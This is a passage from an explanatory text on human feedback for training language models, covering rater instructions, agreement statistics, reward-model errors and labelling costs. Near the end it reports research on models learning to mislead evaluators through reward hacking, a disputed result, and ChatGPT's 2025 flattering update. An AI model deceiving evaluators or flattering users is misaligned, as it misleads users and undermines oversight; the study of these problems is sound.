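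Ranking concision low may have affected what the policies learned. They wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users had, and correcting for length lowered their win rate against the human summaries by about five percentage points. Stiennon and colleagues called the choice of how to balance brevity and coverage arbitrary. The reward model also contributed by favoring length more than the raters did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

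### Guessing what a stranger wanted

The raters for InstructGPT had to work out what a customer wanted before they could judge whether an answer was good. Some customers wrote a plain instruction, such as a request for a story about a wise frog. Others typed only the beginning of a text, such as a story about a frog named Julius, and the rater had to infer that they wanted the rest. A customer might also enter several film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by an unmarked one that they wanted classified. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to do their best to infer what the customer intended and to skip a request if the task was very unclear.

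The researchers revised their instructions repeatedly during the project. They published excerpts from the version used for the final evaluations, which show how much raters had to infer. A helpful answer should address the question the customer meant to ask, even if it was badly worded. It should not assume that "football" means American football. If a customer wants a polite reply declining an emailed invitation, the model should not invent a reason, but it may make up the circumstances for an email to Socrates.

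Raters marked the intent as unclear in about 8% of the test requests. For the other 92%, nobody could ask the customers whether the raters had guessed correctly, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the raters' guesses might differ from what the customers intended. They told raters to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would "rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help. This test relied on the raters' own taste again, although it followed several pages of guidance on how to apply someone else's.

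### Helpfulness first in training, last in evaluation

Raters comparing answers for training were told to put helpfulness to the customer above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed the order because truthfulness and harmlessness were "what we really care about".

Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first in training because they had not decided when a model should refuse a request. If harmlessness came first, raters would often have to prefer a refusal to a useful answer. The right amount of caution depends on the application, so they thought it should probably be adjustable when the model is in use. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would turn down innocent requests. They left these decisions to later work.

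Raters could depart from the evaluation order and favour the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine, law or loan applications. If two answers were about equally helpful, raters were to give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the people it would affect.

InstructGPT behaved much as the order of priorities in its training would suggest. The researchers thought its greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When they asked for respectful text, it produced about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3, but when they asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. This does not prove that the order of priorities was responsible, because the researchers did not train a second model with the order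 reversed, and GPT-3 was worse at following instructions of any kind.

The largest InstructGPT model did well in the evaluations despite the switch, with raters preferring it to GPT-3 85% of the time. Most requests from customers probably did not require the model to choose between being helpful and being harmless, since raters marked only about 7% of the requests in the reward model's training set as involving sensitive content.

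The researchers also told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, and listed factors such as the density of the ball. Admitting uncertainty is good when the answer is uncertain, but the reward model seems to have learned to give higher scores to hedging phrases even when the answer is clear.

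### Why "potentially harmful" was too vague

Early in the InstructGPT project, raters also had to say whether each answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer. A toxic passage is harmful if a chatbot sends it to a customer, but it may be useful to someone building a program that detects toxic text. OpenAI's customers were only trying out the models, so raters usually had no finished product to consider.

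The researchers replaced it with narrower questions about whether an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrated a protected group, contained sexual or violent content, or gave harmful advice. Raters could answer most of these just by reading the text, but the questions did not measure how much harm an answer would eventually do. Many of the faults were also so rare in answers to customers' requests that the researchers could not find significant differences between their models.

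### Leaving it to the workers

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, because they thought human feedback was most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are hard to write down.

Workers got basic instructions in a pop-up window and examples on a linked page. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. But the researchers didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Clicking a link takes a few seconds, so telling workers to value honesty in general evidently did not make them check for it.

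When workers were asked to provoke bad behaviour, they continued each conversation from the more harmful reply. This let them explore how badly a conversation could go, but the data then had few examples of how a model should recover. The researchers came to think that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and recommended that others ask workers to choose the better reply.

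Anthropic's separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness also show how much a policy depends on what raters were asked to judge. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance at predicting raters' choices in the other. Policies trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than policies trained on both. The two sets differed in their conversations as well as their instructions, so these results don't isolate the effect of the wording. But they suggest that raters who are asked only about helpfulness give little weight to harmlessness.

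### Sparrow's written rules

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, took the opposite approach with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions with evidence from web searches. They divided good conversation into 23 rules, each short enough to understand without reading the others. The rules prohibited Sparrow from making threatening statements, claiming to have feelings, pretending to have a body or offering financial advice, though it could answer general questions about investment.

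The researchers drew the rules about harm from published work on harmful language and consulted a legal expert at the company about medical, legal and financial advice. They based most of the rules about helpfulness on mistakes they had seen an early model make. They did not consider the list complete.

Raters did two main tasks. In one, they chose the reply they thought best. In the other, they saw one rule and tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation. They then rated whether it had, on a scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". Some felt uneasy about this role. One wrote, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said", and the researchers changed the instructions to acknowledge that such conversations might not reflect a rater's beliefs.

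Each task trained its own kind of reward model, and the researchers combined the scores in a formula:

$$R = R_{\text{preference}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule }i} - \text{penalties}$$

Here n is the number of rules, and the penalties are for long or badly formatted replies. The summarization raters of 2020 had learned through practice how to weigh one quality against another. Sparrow's raters never had to weigh a broken rule against a more useful answer, because the formula set the relative weight of each. The formula averages the rule scores, so each rule counts for less when there are more rules.

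After training, when people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. It also often copied text word for word from its search results, as the 2019 summarizer had copied from articles. Glaese and colleagues thought further rules would probably reduce the copying.

### One general rule or many specific ones

Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules work better than a general one. They collected 1,078 conversations with an early model. In about half, participants tried to make it break one specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it say anything harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged the conversations against the general rule and the specific ones, with two people judging each rule.

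Participants given a specific rule to target were more likely to get the model to break it. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which participants with the general rule seldom thought to try, although it was on their list. So an item in a long set of instructions may have little effect unless somebody points it out to the rater.

Raters also agreed more when they were asked about specific rules. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. The conversations were the same, so the difference comes from the question.

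But higher agreement does not show that the specific rules described harm better. Participants who worked from the general rule found harms that no specific rule covered, such as dangerous information, in at least 19 of their 566 conversations. Two raters who followed the specific rules correctly would have agreed that these conversations broke none of them. Precise questions make raters more consistent partly because they exclude anything the researchers did not think of.

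Third, a reward model that received the text of each rule detected violations better than one trained to give a single verdict on safety. It gave a bad conversation a higher violation score than an acceptable one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the single-verdict model. With half the training data, the model given the rules still reached 81%. Both models learned from the same specific judgments, so the difference shows the value of giving rules to a reward model, not to raters.

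### Specifications and rubrics

Companies now publish some of the standards they once gave only to raters. OpenAI released its Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave, in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. The company said it intended to use the document to guide its researchers and the people who supply human feedback. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of developers who build products with the model, and developers' instructions above those of users. Developers can describe the setting and adjust some of the model's behaviour to fit it, which addresses part of the problem that led the InstructGPT researchers to put off decisions about refusals.

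Other projects use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, 262 doctors wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations. An answer might gain points for advising emergency care or lose them for leaving out a warning. A language model checks each new answer against the criteria and adds up the points, so the doctors do not need to read it. Researchers have also used such rubrics as rewards in training.

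Comparisons had let people avoid defining a goal such as a good backflip. With a rubric, people again write down what they want in advance, though in ordinary language, and a language model applies it. A policy can therefore exploit whatever the rubric leaves out, as it could with the bullet points of 2019.

### The rater's preference or the researcher's?

When raters follow detailed instructions, their comparisons mostly reflect the researcher's preferences. The summarization team said so, and Sparrow's raters had to pass a test on examples whose correct answers the researchers had chosen. Ouyang and colleagues said InstructGPT was trained on their own preferences as well as their contractors', because they wrote the instructions and settled the difficult cases.

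But no instructions were complete enough to exclude the rater's own preferences, as the Enduro labels show. A label recorded whether the rater had understood the rule when a rule settled the choice, and the rater's taste, habits or shortcuts when none did. Both kinds of label had the same form, so the reward model had no way to separate them.

Loose instructions do not solve this, because workers choosing quickly may pick something they wouldn't want after checking. People who preferred replies with broken links presumably didn't want broken links. Sparrow's raters gave their own preferences in one task and applied the researchers' rules in another. This is more transparent, because anyone who disagrees with a rule can at least see it and remove it from the formula.

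It can also be hard to say what the researchers prefer. Glaese and colleagues printed a discussion of a conversation in which a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend. One author objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. Another pointed out that Sparrow had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, as the user had said. The first author then decided that the conversation was pretty good, while a third still had a small objection.

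## How often did raters agree, and what does agreement show?

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project and its 2022 InstructGPT project, two raters who compared the same pair of texts chose the same one about three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time by chance. Most other projects reported lower figures. Researchers paid attention to agreement because a text has no true score to check a rater's choice against. But agreement only shows that raters judge alike, which may be because they recognise quality or because they take the same shortcut.

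### Correcting for luck

The agreement rate is how often two people make the same choice on the same comparison. Raw rates from different projects can mislead, because people who guess will match 50% of the time with two options but only 25% of the time with four. A standard correction allows for this:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 if raters match no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always match. An agreement rate of 60% becomes 0.20 with two equally likely options and 0.47 with four.

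The level of agreement expected by chance also depends on how often people choose each option. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), students compared pairs of replies and could say that neither was better. They chose the first reply 43% of the time, the second 37% and neither 20%. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree about 36% of the time (0.43² + 0.37² + 0.20²).

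The correction does not account for how hard the pairs are to compare. People agree more when one text is plainly worse, so a project can get higher agreement by asking about easier pairs. Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. Sparrow's raters agreed more about specific rules than about harm in general.

Christiano and colleagues reported no agreement rate in 2017. They had less need for one because most of their robots and games had a true score. Ibarz and colleagues later compared labels directly with the true score and estimated that 5–10% of the labels were mistakes.

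### The figures from 2019 to 2025

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had five different raters answer 5% of all questions. They then took 100 of these questions for each of two tasks, all with texts from the original model, and two authors answered each one. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two raters agreed 46% of the time, an author and a rater 38%, and two authors 61%.

Their paper is inconsistent about these numbers. The main text gives 46% for summaries and 38% for cheerful stories as the rates of agreement between authors and raters. An appendix table, which has a separate row for each pairing, lists the same figures as the rates between two raters. The table is more detailed and probably correct.

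In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to choose between two summaries. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, though the margins of error are wide enough that the true rates could be equal. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same policy trained by reinforcement learning.

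Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, a difference larger than the margin of error. This is surprising because the screening test had favoured people whose rankings matched the researchers'. A higher agreement rate does not prove that raters are better, since the two groups may have judged different answers, or the unscreened group may have relied more on features that anyone would notice, such as length.

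At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues measured agreement only after the fact, on about 320 comparisons. Workers matched the company's researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. Such a result was to be expected, since the workers had mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant.

Even careful selection does not guarantee high agreement. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues gave 34 people from Mechanical Turk a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with the authors more than 70% of the time. Afterward, a selected rater matched the majority of three others only 66% of the time. If raters err independently, that corresponds to about 62% agreement between two individuals, because a majority is more reliable than one person. Some people can also pass such a short test by luck, since someone whose true rate of agreement with the authors is 62% has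 about a one in five chance of passing.

| Project | Who was compared | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Two raters | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| | Author and rater | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two authors | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful stories | Two raters | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Author and rater | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
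| | Two authors | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher and rater | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two training raters | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| | Two unscreened raters | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and worker | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Rater and majority of three | 2 | 66% | 0.32 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two students | 3 | 59% | 0.36 |

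### What improved between 2019 and 2020

On Reddit summaries, the corrected agreement between researchers and raters rose from 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54 in 2020. Agreement among researchers hardly changed, going from 0.48 to 0.46. This suggests that the task was about as hard for researchers as before, and that raters had become much better at applying the researchers' standard. That fits the effort Stiennon and colleagues put into training raters and discussing difficult cases with them.

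The samples differ in several ways, however. People in 2019 chose among four texts by a model that had never learned to summarize, while people in 2020 chose between two texts by a model that had. The 2020 researchers had also removed the shortest human-written summaries from their data, and they left out comparisons in which either person had no preference, which probably included some of the hardest comparisons.

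Stiennon and colleagues also took the 77% from summaries by a single model, because researchers had labelled more of that model's summaries than any other's. Raters matched each other only 69% of the time on those summaries, less often than they matched researchers, so the researchers may have happened to check easier questions or better raters. For the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time, or 0.46 after correction, which is still far above 0.17.

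The 2019 figures also suggest why agreement with the authors was so low. Suppose that authors and raters are all looking for the same best text, and that each sometimes misses it independently of the others. The corrected agreement between an author and a rater should then be the geometric mean of the agreement within each group. For summaries this is

$$\sqrt{0.28 \times 0.48} \approx 0.37$$

which corresponds to a raw agreement of 52%. The actual figure was 38%, with a margin of about five points. For cheerful stories, the same calculation predicts 47%, and the actual figure was 44%.

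Raters judged cheerfulness much as the authors did, but less carefully. Their agreement with one another about summaries was partly based on something the authors weren't looking for. The sample was small, but this is the pattern we would expect if many raters were checking for copied sentences, as the authors suspected.

### How often is one rater right?

Agreement can also give an estimate of how often a single rater is right, if each comparison has a right answer and raters make mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability p, then

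$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72$$

where 72% is how often Stiennon and colleagues' raters agreed with one another across the training data. The solution is p ≈ 0.83, so a rater would be right about 83% of the time.

Now suppose that three raters vote. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.92$$

If the majority of three raters is right 92% of the time and a researcher, like a single rater, is right 83% of the time, the majority and the researcher should agree in 0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17 of cases, or about 78%. Stiennon and colleagues tested this on comparisons that enough raters had judged. Agreement with researchers rose from 72% for one rater to 77% for the majority of three, close to the prediction.

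This counts against another explanation of the 72%, which is that people always agree on 44% of comparisons and choose at random on the other 56%. They would then also agree 72% of the time overall, but the majority of three random choices predicts a researcher's random choice no better than a single one does. The majority would therefore still match the researcher 72% of the time.

A different experiment gives a similar estimate. Stiennon and colleagues had raters make small edits to improve summaries, then asked other people to choose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. They chose the edited version 84% of the time. An editor can also make a summary worse, so this is only a rough check.

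The calculation treats every comparison as equally hard, which is clearly wrong. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) shows two comparisons from the same data that 22 people had judged. All 22 chose the same summary in one, and they split 11 to 11 in the other. If every rater were right 83% of the time on every question, an even split among 22 people would happen about once in 3,500 comparisons. Gooding and Mansoor picked these examples to show a contrast, but it is still far more likely that comparisons vary in difficulty. The 83% is therefore an average, and a rater may do little better than chance on the hardest pairs.

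### Mistakes and differences of opinion

The same arithmetic applies even if nobody makes mistakes. If 17% of people sincerely prefer the other summary, two people chosen at random agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three predicts a researcher's choice better than one person does. Researchers need other evidence to separate mistakes from differences of opinion.

Some disagreements disappear when people discuss them. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed on 65–80% of comparisons when they judged alone, depending on the difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing them. Presumably one of them had often missed something in the post. But people may also give way to a colleague, and the researchers may not have chosen the comparisons to discuss at random, so corrected mistakes may not explain all of the difference.

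Other disagreements look like real differences over what matters in a summary. A woman planning her wedding wrote on Reddit that she was anxious about trying on dresses without her mother, who had left when she was 14. She was afraid of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, and she was also having trouble organising her bridesmaids. One summary covered both worries but wrongly said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other said only that she thought she would cry and offend her mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the post. Four raters preferred the first summary and three the second. They could all have read carefully and still disagreed about whether covering more of the post made up for an error, which the ranked instructions did not settle.

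Dsouza and Kovatchev tested how consistent each person's judgments are. They gave 33 computer science students an hour of training and asked them to judge the quality of replies from Anthropic's published data, but did not define quality. Each student judged the same replies in two ways at different times, by comparing pairs and by rating each reply from 1 to 5. Two students judged each pair.

The choice implied by a student's ratings matched the same student's direct choice only 60% of the time. Two different students comparing the same pair agreed 59% of the time. If the disagreements came only from students holding different firm opinions, each student should have agreed with herself much more often than with a classmate. The similar rates suggest that many of their judgments were unsteady.

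Part of the mismatch came from students who saw no difference in one format and a small one in the other. If these cases count as agreement, a student's answers in the two formats matched 88% of the time, while two students comparing pairs agreed 81% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev think that comparing and rating may measure somewhat different things. If so, a student can give different answers in the two formats without making a mistake.

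The researchers listed the replies on which students disagreed most in each format, and only about a quarter appeared on both lists. This suggests that disagreement often depends on the question and who answers it, as well as on the text. But with only two students per reply, chance strongly affects which replies are listed.

The study also found no sign that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. Students agreed on the better reply 59% of the time when they compared replies directly and 54% of the time when the researchers inferred their preferences from ratings. After correcting for chance, the two levels of agreement were almost equal. This weakens the usual argument for comparisons, at least for replies that raters can judge in one or two sittings. The study did not test whether raters' standards drift as a policy improves, because it involved no policy training.

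### What happens when researchers remove disagreement

The summarization team's reward model did not improve when the team left out the raters who disagreed most, or when it left out answers given with little confidence. This suggests that most of the disagreement was not careless error.

Labels that are right 65% of the time still push the reward model in the right direction more often than the wrong one. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out over thousands of labels while the correct information adds up, so removing these labels loses useful information along with the errors.

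Gooding and Mansoor studied which comparisons are most useful for training a reward model. From summarization data that several people had labelled, they made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one chosen at random. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

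The model trained on the comparisons with the lowest agreement was clearly the least accurate, so agreement matters. But the most accurate model was trained on a spread of agreement levels, not on the highest agreement. Gooding and Mansoor explain this with two pairs of amateur copies of the Mona Lisa. If one copy is terrible and the other decent, everyone agrees on which is better, but a model learns little about what makes a good copy. A choice between two decent copies can teach it more, even though fewer people agree. The test comparisons also had the usual mixture of difficulty, which gave an advantage to models trained on a similar mixture.

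Selecting for agreement also affected which qualities the reward models scored highly. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order. For factual consistency, the correlation was 0.75 for the high-agreement model and 0.35 for the model trained on the spread. For choosing the important content, it was 0.51 for the high-agreement model and 0.74 for the other. A team that keeps only undisputed comparisons may therefore unintentionally change what its policy learns to do.

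Noisy labels do cause a problem that average accuracy can hide. Dubois and colleagues trained policies on three kinds of labels: from people, from a language model with a single set of instructions, and from a varied pool of simulated raters with a quarter of the answers deliberately reversed. Policies trained on the single language model's consistent labels kept improving, as judged by that model, as long as training raised the predicted score. Policies trained on labels from people or the noisy pool improved at first and then got worse while the predicted score kept rising. Most of this effect came from the reversed answers. A reward model trained on inconsistent labels can therefore be useful for a while and then become easier to exploit, which is one reason to want more agreement even if filtering does not provide it.

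### How a reward model compares with a person

Researchers often judge a reward model by comparing how often it predicts a rater's choice with how often raters agree with each other. By this measure, the reward models of 2020 and 2022 were about as good as a person. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model predicted raters' choices 66.5% of the time on news articles, which it had never seen in training, while raters predicted one another's choices 66.9% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which those raters agreed.

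A model can predict raters' choices more accurately than raters predict each other's. When two raters disagree, either may be wrong, but a perfect model would fail to predict a choice only when the rater was wrong. If raters are right 83% of the time, a perfect model would predict 83% of their choices, well above the 72% rate at which they agree with each other. The models of 2022 therefore had room to improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that accuracy improved slowly, by about 1.1 percentage points each time they doubled the number of labels and 1.8 each time they doubled the size of the model.

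A reward model can also agree more often with researchers than with the raters who trained it. On summaries by one of the imitating models, the larger reward model matched researchers 78% of the time and raters 71% of the time. It had learned from many raters, so each rater's mistakes had less effect on it. Bai and colleagues found something similar at Anthropic, where the largest reward model agreed with researchers slightly more often than the workers did.

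These averages mostly come from texts that are fairly easy to tell apart, unlike those produced by reinforcement learning. When both summaries came from Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy after reinforcement learning, raters agreed with one another only 60% of the time (±6 points), and the reward model agreed with a rater 62% of the time. Corrected for chance, the raters' agreement was about 0.2, less than half its value across the training data. Bai and colleagues likewise found that their reward models became less accurate when both replies had high scores. As policies improve, raters' comparisons therefore give the reward model less information.

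A reward model can also agree well with raters on average and still make odd mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added a pointless "What should I do?" to the end. Their smaller reward model preferred the altered version about two thirds of the time, probably because many posts in the training data did ask for advice and it had learned to favor such endings. The larger model usually preferred the original, but in another test it chose a post's title over the same title written twice only 58% of the time. Few raters would have seen summaries like these, so agreement with raters on ordinary summaries could not reveal these errors.

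### When raters agree and are wrong

Extra raters and larger reward models reduce errors that people make independently, but not errors that people share. If three raters all accept a false statement because it sounds well informed, the majority accepts it too, and the reward model learns to score such statements highly. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters who trained it. A high win rate from those raters shows that the model has learned to produce what they prefer, perhaps partly by exploiting their habits.

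Dubois and colleagues selected raters who agreed with them, but these raters tended to prefer longer answers. In the raters' judgments, a small open model trained by reinforcement learning had a 55% win rate against an older OpenAI model, slightly above ChatGPT's 53% against the same model. Dubois and colleagues thought this was probably because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. Longer answers are often better, but the raters' agreement does not show whether they were better here.

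Bai and colleagues found more worrying errors when they tested a reward model on pairs of answers that researchers had written. It chose the intended answer 86% of the time, compared with 75% for an average person in another group's test. But it was confidently wrong about a few pairs, and in all of these one answer admitted ignorance while the other was fluent and misleading. In a pair about how American presidential elections work, the reward model strongly preferred the false answer. That answer claimed to quote a government website and said that there were 270 electors, of whom a candidate needed at least 250, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270. The other answer apologised for not knowing and suggested Google.

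This does not prove that the workers would also have chosen it. The reward model had trained only on text written by models, so it may have scored an answer written by a researcher inaccurately. But the same workers had often preferred replies with broken links. Labels from people who rarely check facts do little to train a reward model to distinguish a correct answer from one that merely sounds correct.

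Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Wen and colleagues reported that the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs.

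They also trained models that were rewarded only for correct answers. The models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, this reward did not favour better explanations, so people found the explanations unconvincing, often said they were unsure, and could fail to recognise a correct answer.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast serious doubt on the main result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. They fixed these for one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training on human approval misleads people. One corrected experiment cannot show that the effect never occurs, and Chandna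 and colleagues say they are not questioning the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The evidence that training on approval can produce flattery is clearer. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse whatever they said. The company said one contributing change was a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. These ratings came from users judging single answers, not from trained raters comparing two. The update had done well in trials with users, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway and later said this was the wrong decision.

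## What did a comparison cost?

Getting a second or third opinion on each comparison makes labels more reliable but costs money. It costs far more when raters have to read than when they watch a clip lasting a second or two. The researchers who had contractors compare pairs of Atari clips in 2017 estimated that each comparison cost less than a cent in contractor time. In 2023, a crowdworker's comparison of two chatbot answers cost about 30 cents. Three minutes of a civil rights lawyer's time in 2026 can cost $20. Few research teams have published both their hours and their wages, so calculating a price usually requires assuming one of the two.

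### Less than a cent for two clips

Christiano and colleagues estimated that collecting 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours. At the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that comes to about $36, or 0.7 cents per label. The computing cost about $25, for about a day of training on a machine rented at roughly $700 a month.

The researchers used the legal minimum wage to show the scale of the cost and did not report what they actually paid. Five hours for 5,000 labels works out at 3.6 seconds each, near the fast end of the three to five seconds they reported for an average comparison. At five seconds each, the same labels would take almost seven hours and cost about $50.

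The estimate covers only the time contractors spent choosing between clips. It leaves out the time they spent waiting for new clips and the five minutes they spent playing beforehand, which is about as long as 80 comparisons take. It also leaves out the researchers' work on guides, timetables and messages, which costs far more than $7.25 an hour.

These other costs may have mattered more than wages. If a second run with human labels had cost only $36 more in labour, the researchers would have had little reason to stop at one run per task. An author labelled two of the robot tasks because time was short, which also suggests that the difficulty was getting people to label on schedule.

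Still, the estimate shows how much a reward model saves. An Atari run of 50 million steps is about 930 hours of play at normal speed. Paying someone the minimum wage to watch all of it and give every reward would cost about $6,700. Training would also have to slow to normal speed, so a run that took about a day would take more than five weeks without a break. The labels cost $36 out of a total of about $61, so halving their number would have saved only another $18.

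### Minutes of reading for two summaries

For the 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons, which they said took "thousands of labeler hours", without giving an exact figure. If the total was 3,000 hours, each comparison took an average of 167 seconds, about 46 times as long as in 2017. The average would be 111 seconds with 2,000 hours and 278 seconds with 5,000.

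The researchers paid by the hour but did not publish the rate. At the same notional $7.25, 3,000 hours would cost $21,750, or 34 cents per comparison.

Reading explains much of the increase. In one comparison that the researchers picked at random, a pet owner asks about fleas that resist the usual treatments. The post is about 270 words long and takes roughly a minute to read. The rater also had to read two summaries and write an interpretation of each. The total may also include paid training and questions that several raters answered. If so, an ordinary comparison took less time than the average suggests.

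Training the larger policy by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. This would cost $8,000 at the 2017 price of about $25 a day, though a language model probably needed more expensive GPUs. The labels were used for several reward models and policies, while the 320 GPU-days were for fine-tuning one policy, so the labour and computing costs are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that both had become several hundred times higher than in an Atari run.

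Each doubling of the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. If the first 64,832 labels took 3,000 hours, the next 1.1 points would take about another 3,000 hours, and the 1.1 after that about 6,000.

This helps explain why the researchers usually bought one opinion per comparison. With three opinions each, the same budget would have covered a third as many comparisons. By their trend, that would have lowered the reward model's accuracy by about 1.7 points, before counting any gain from more reliable labels. They did not report how large that gain would be.

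Cost also kept the experiment from showing whether comparing summaries was a better use of the raters' time than writing them. The policies beat models that had imitated Reddit users' summaries, but the raters could have spent those thousands of hours writing careful summaries for a model to imitate. The researchers acknowledged that comparing the policies with such a model would have been the fair test, but said it was too expensive.

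### Six pairs or thirty-six from one ranking

Ranking four to nine answers at once, as Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT's contractors do, lowers the price of a pair because contractors read each answer only once. Write q for the time it takes to read a request and a for the time to read one answer. A separate comparison takes q + 2a. A ranking of K answers takes about q + Ka, plus some time for sorting, and produces K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The reading time per pair is therefore

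$$\frac{q+Ka}{K(K-1)/2}$$

Suppose a request takes 30 seconds to read and each answer takes 60. Comparing two answers then takes 150 seconds. Ranking four answers takes 270 seconds and gives 6 pairs, or 45 seconds per pair. Ranking nine takes 570 seconds and gives 36 pairs, or about 16 seconds per pair.

The reward model's training set had 33,207 requests. At 6 to 36 pairs per request, that makes about 0.2 to 1.2 million pairs. The true number was lower because contractors could mark answers as equally good, and the researchers dropped these ties. For example, if a contractor sorted nine answers into three tied groups of three, only 27 of the 36 pairs would remain.

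These pairs are not independent evidence. A contractor who ranks answer A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C, so the third pair adds no information. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs but carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, because nine answers can be ordered in only 362,880 ways. Thirty-six independent choices between two answers could carry 36 bits. A million pairs from 33,207 requests therefore give a reward model much less information than a million judgments of different requests would.

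Ranking still yields more information for the time spent reading. In the example above, ranking nine answers takes about 31 seconds of reading per bit, while a separate comparison takes 150 seconds and yields at most one bit.

Besides ranking the answers, the contractors scored each one from 1 to 7 and answered up to 11 yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content. The researchers needed rankings for another 17,887 requests to check the reward model, more than half the number in the training set.

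Ouyang and colleagues describe their hiring and labelling but don't report pay rates or total hours, so readers can't work out a price per pair. In their survey, 17 of the 19 contractors who replied agreed that their pay was fair, and the other two were neutral. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the replies cover only about half of a team of about 40. What counts as fair pay also depends on where someone lives, and many of those who replied were from the Philippines or Bangladesh.

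The InstructGPT researchers said that the labels and computing together cost a fraction of what OpenAI spent training GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training. Even so, they said cost was the reason only one contractor judged most comparisons.

### Thirty cents on Mechanical Turk

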